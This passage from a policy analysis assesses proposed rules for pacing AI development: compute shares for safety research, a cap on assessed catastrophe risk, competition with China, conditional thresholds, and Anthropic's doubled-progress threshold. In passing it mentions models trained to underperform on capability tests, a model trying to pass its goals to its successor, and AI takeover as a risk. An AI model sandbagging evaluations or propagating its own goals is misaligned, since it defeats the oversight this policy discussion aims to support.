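Companies could also get around the customer share. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The company could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch cheating if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the same access as trusted employees.

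The safety share is harder to check, because most research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does. The forecasters propose that companies publish the code and results of this research. A company that spent the share on capabilities would then bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mostly need to check that the code and results had been published.

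Publication could also make the research less relevant to the models in use, because researchers might avoid testing the company's real training methods to keep them from leaking. The forecasters would start with a share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share to perhaps 25% only if the research proved useful for safety without advancing capabilities too much.

Regulators would adjust the shares according to how fast capabilities were advancing, measured by something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests, but auditors might expose this by training a model further on research tasks and checking whether its scores jumped. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities that matter most to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even when companies are honest.

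The forecasters' main doubt about fixed shares is that most of the extra time comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have that time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. They have a similar doubt about the lag, although it does better in this respect.

### A cap on assessed risk

The forecasters would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if governments could run it well. Several outside assessors would work inside each company with the same access as employees. They would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a limit.

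Of the four rules, a risk cap could best match the time available for fixing a problem to the time needed. If staff caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, assessors would raise their risk estimates, and the company would have a reason to withdraw the model until it was fixed. Under a nine-month lag, the company could put the same model to work on day 270 whether or not anyone had fixed it. A risk cap would also reward precautions other than waiting, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable or naming someone with the authority to withdraw a model.

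The AI Futures Project illustrates the limit with assumed numbers. Takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes power from humans. The rule lowers that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, this works out at roughly 1% per company per month:

**total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)^(companies × months)**

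For three companies over 18 months, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. If takeoff lasted 30 months at the same monthly limit, the total would be about 60%. So if the rule lengthens takeoff, the monthly limit has to become stricter to keep the total from rising.

The forecasters acknowledge that 1% is an enormous risk to permit. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. The forecasters also doubt that companies could easily meet even the 1% limit during a fast takeoff.

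A breach of a 1% limit on the chance of catastrophe would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe that chance directly. Assessors could draw on tests, incident records and comprehension audits, but they would still have to turn that evidence into a probability. METR's existing risk report, which the forecasters cite as a precedent, doesn't include one. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing shares are cruder, but a company that exceeds one leaves evidence that others can check.

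The authors call all these proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them. They agree that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can replace a leading company's coding staff. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already help today, but they all favour a moderate trial now.

### Competition with China

Any rule that slows only American companies gives Chinese companies time to catch up. In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. It thought China would need longer, about a year, to close the gap if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and algorithms. By December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese open model only about three months behind the best public closed ones. The American lead may be longer,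 since that comparison leaves out unreleased models.

On these estimates, domestic rules could gain about a year at most. The lag would shrink the lead more slowly than a pause would, because companies could keep training new models with help from older ones. Racing ahead might not preserve the lead either. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman system soon after they built one. Time spent on security could even lengthen the lead.

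The forecasters would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. This exception makes the rule easier to accept, but it could remove the extra time just when competition is pushing companies to cut their reviews.

An international agreement could add years or even decades to the time available for fixing mistakes. It would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can. The agreement could also leave a large stock of chips unused for AI development. If it collapsed, companies could use them all for research at once, and the resulting takeoff could be very fast.

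### Waiting for evidence of danger

If takeoff turns out to be slow, rules that start now could delay new medicines and economic growth for little benefit. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research group, therefore proposes conditional pacing. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

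Until then, the company would face no limit and people would have no extra time. Even afterwards, capabilities could improve much faster than they do today, because the institute's aim is to avoid daily jumps as large as the one to Mythos.

In the meantime, the institute recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify how its owner uses it. The institute also worries that if nothing is done, a frightened public might demand something worse, such as a ban on new data centres.

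In August, the institute found limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI in general. Anthropic's scores pointed to a faster trend after Mythos, but Epoch AI's did not show a recent speedup. METR's November assessment weakens the case for waiting, at least at Anthropic.

According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei's first concern when he called for a slowdown in September was AI building the next generation of AI. One way to turn such a call into a rule is to set capability checkpoints, where a developer would have to stop at a stated level of AI ability until it had shown that its safeguards were ready for the next level. Checkpoints add time only when a developer reaches one, so a flaw could still pass through several small releases between them.

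Congress may create a more general power. On 19 November, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced plans for a bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This is probably the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice a breach early. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, during which a company on the 63-day schedule of 2026 could train eight successors.

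### Anthropic's doubled-progress threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July already sets a threshold for accelerated research. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research and not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, after readers found the earlier wording unclear.

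Crossing the threshold does not appear to require Anthropic to stop. In February, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement covered by The Next Web. The policy mainly requires a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. Anthropic has supported keeping the option of a slowdown open, but only if rivals near the frontier verifiably slow down too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The threshold therefore provides information but doesn't guarantee extra time to fix mistakes, and a slowdown would depend on verification tools that the letter's signers say don't yet exist.

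The events of 2026 also show that people can be late to recognise that a company has crossed a threshold. In mid-August, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled its pace, but acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In late September, Mowshowitz notes, the company estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speedup was at least 1.5. A later system card implied about 1.7. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

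That same week, METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further and judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. A threshold of exactly 2 falls well inside METR's range of reasonable estimates, so neither conclusion is certain, and Anthropic could honestly dispute a crossing for months.

Some of this delay is unavoidable. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 30. After 113 days, the time between 15 July and METR's review, the newest model is less than 5 points above the old trend. If one model's score can easily be 3 points too high or too low, that gap is weak evidence that progress has sped up. After a year the gap is 15 points, which is much harder to dismiss, but there may be several newer models by then.

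Outsiders can't confirm that a threshold has been crossed either, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take about seven months takes 113 days. A rule meant to take effect at a particular level of capability would therefore need a trigger set about seven months of old-pace progress below that level, or would have to rely on forecasts. Anthropic's definition allows for forecasts because it counts both expected and observed acceleration, but the company makes the forecast itself. A nine-month lag doesn't require an estimate of acceleration, because it depends on the date a model finished training.
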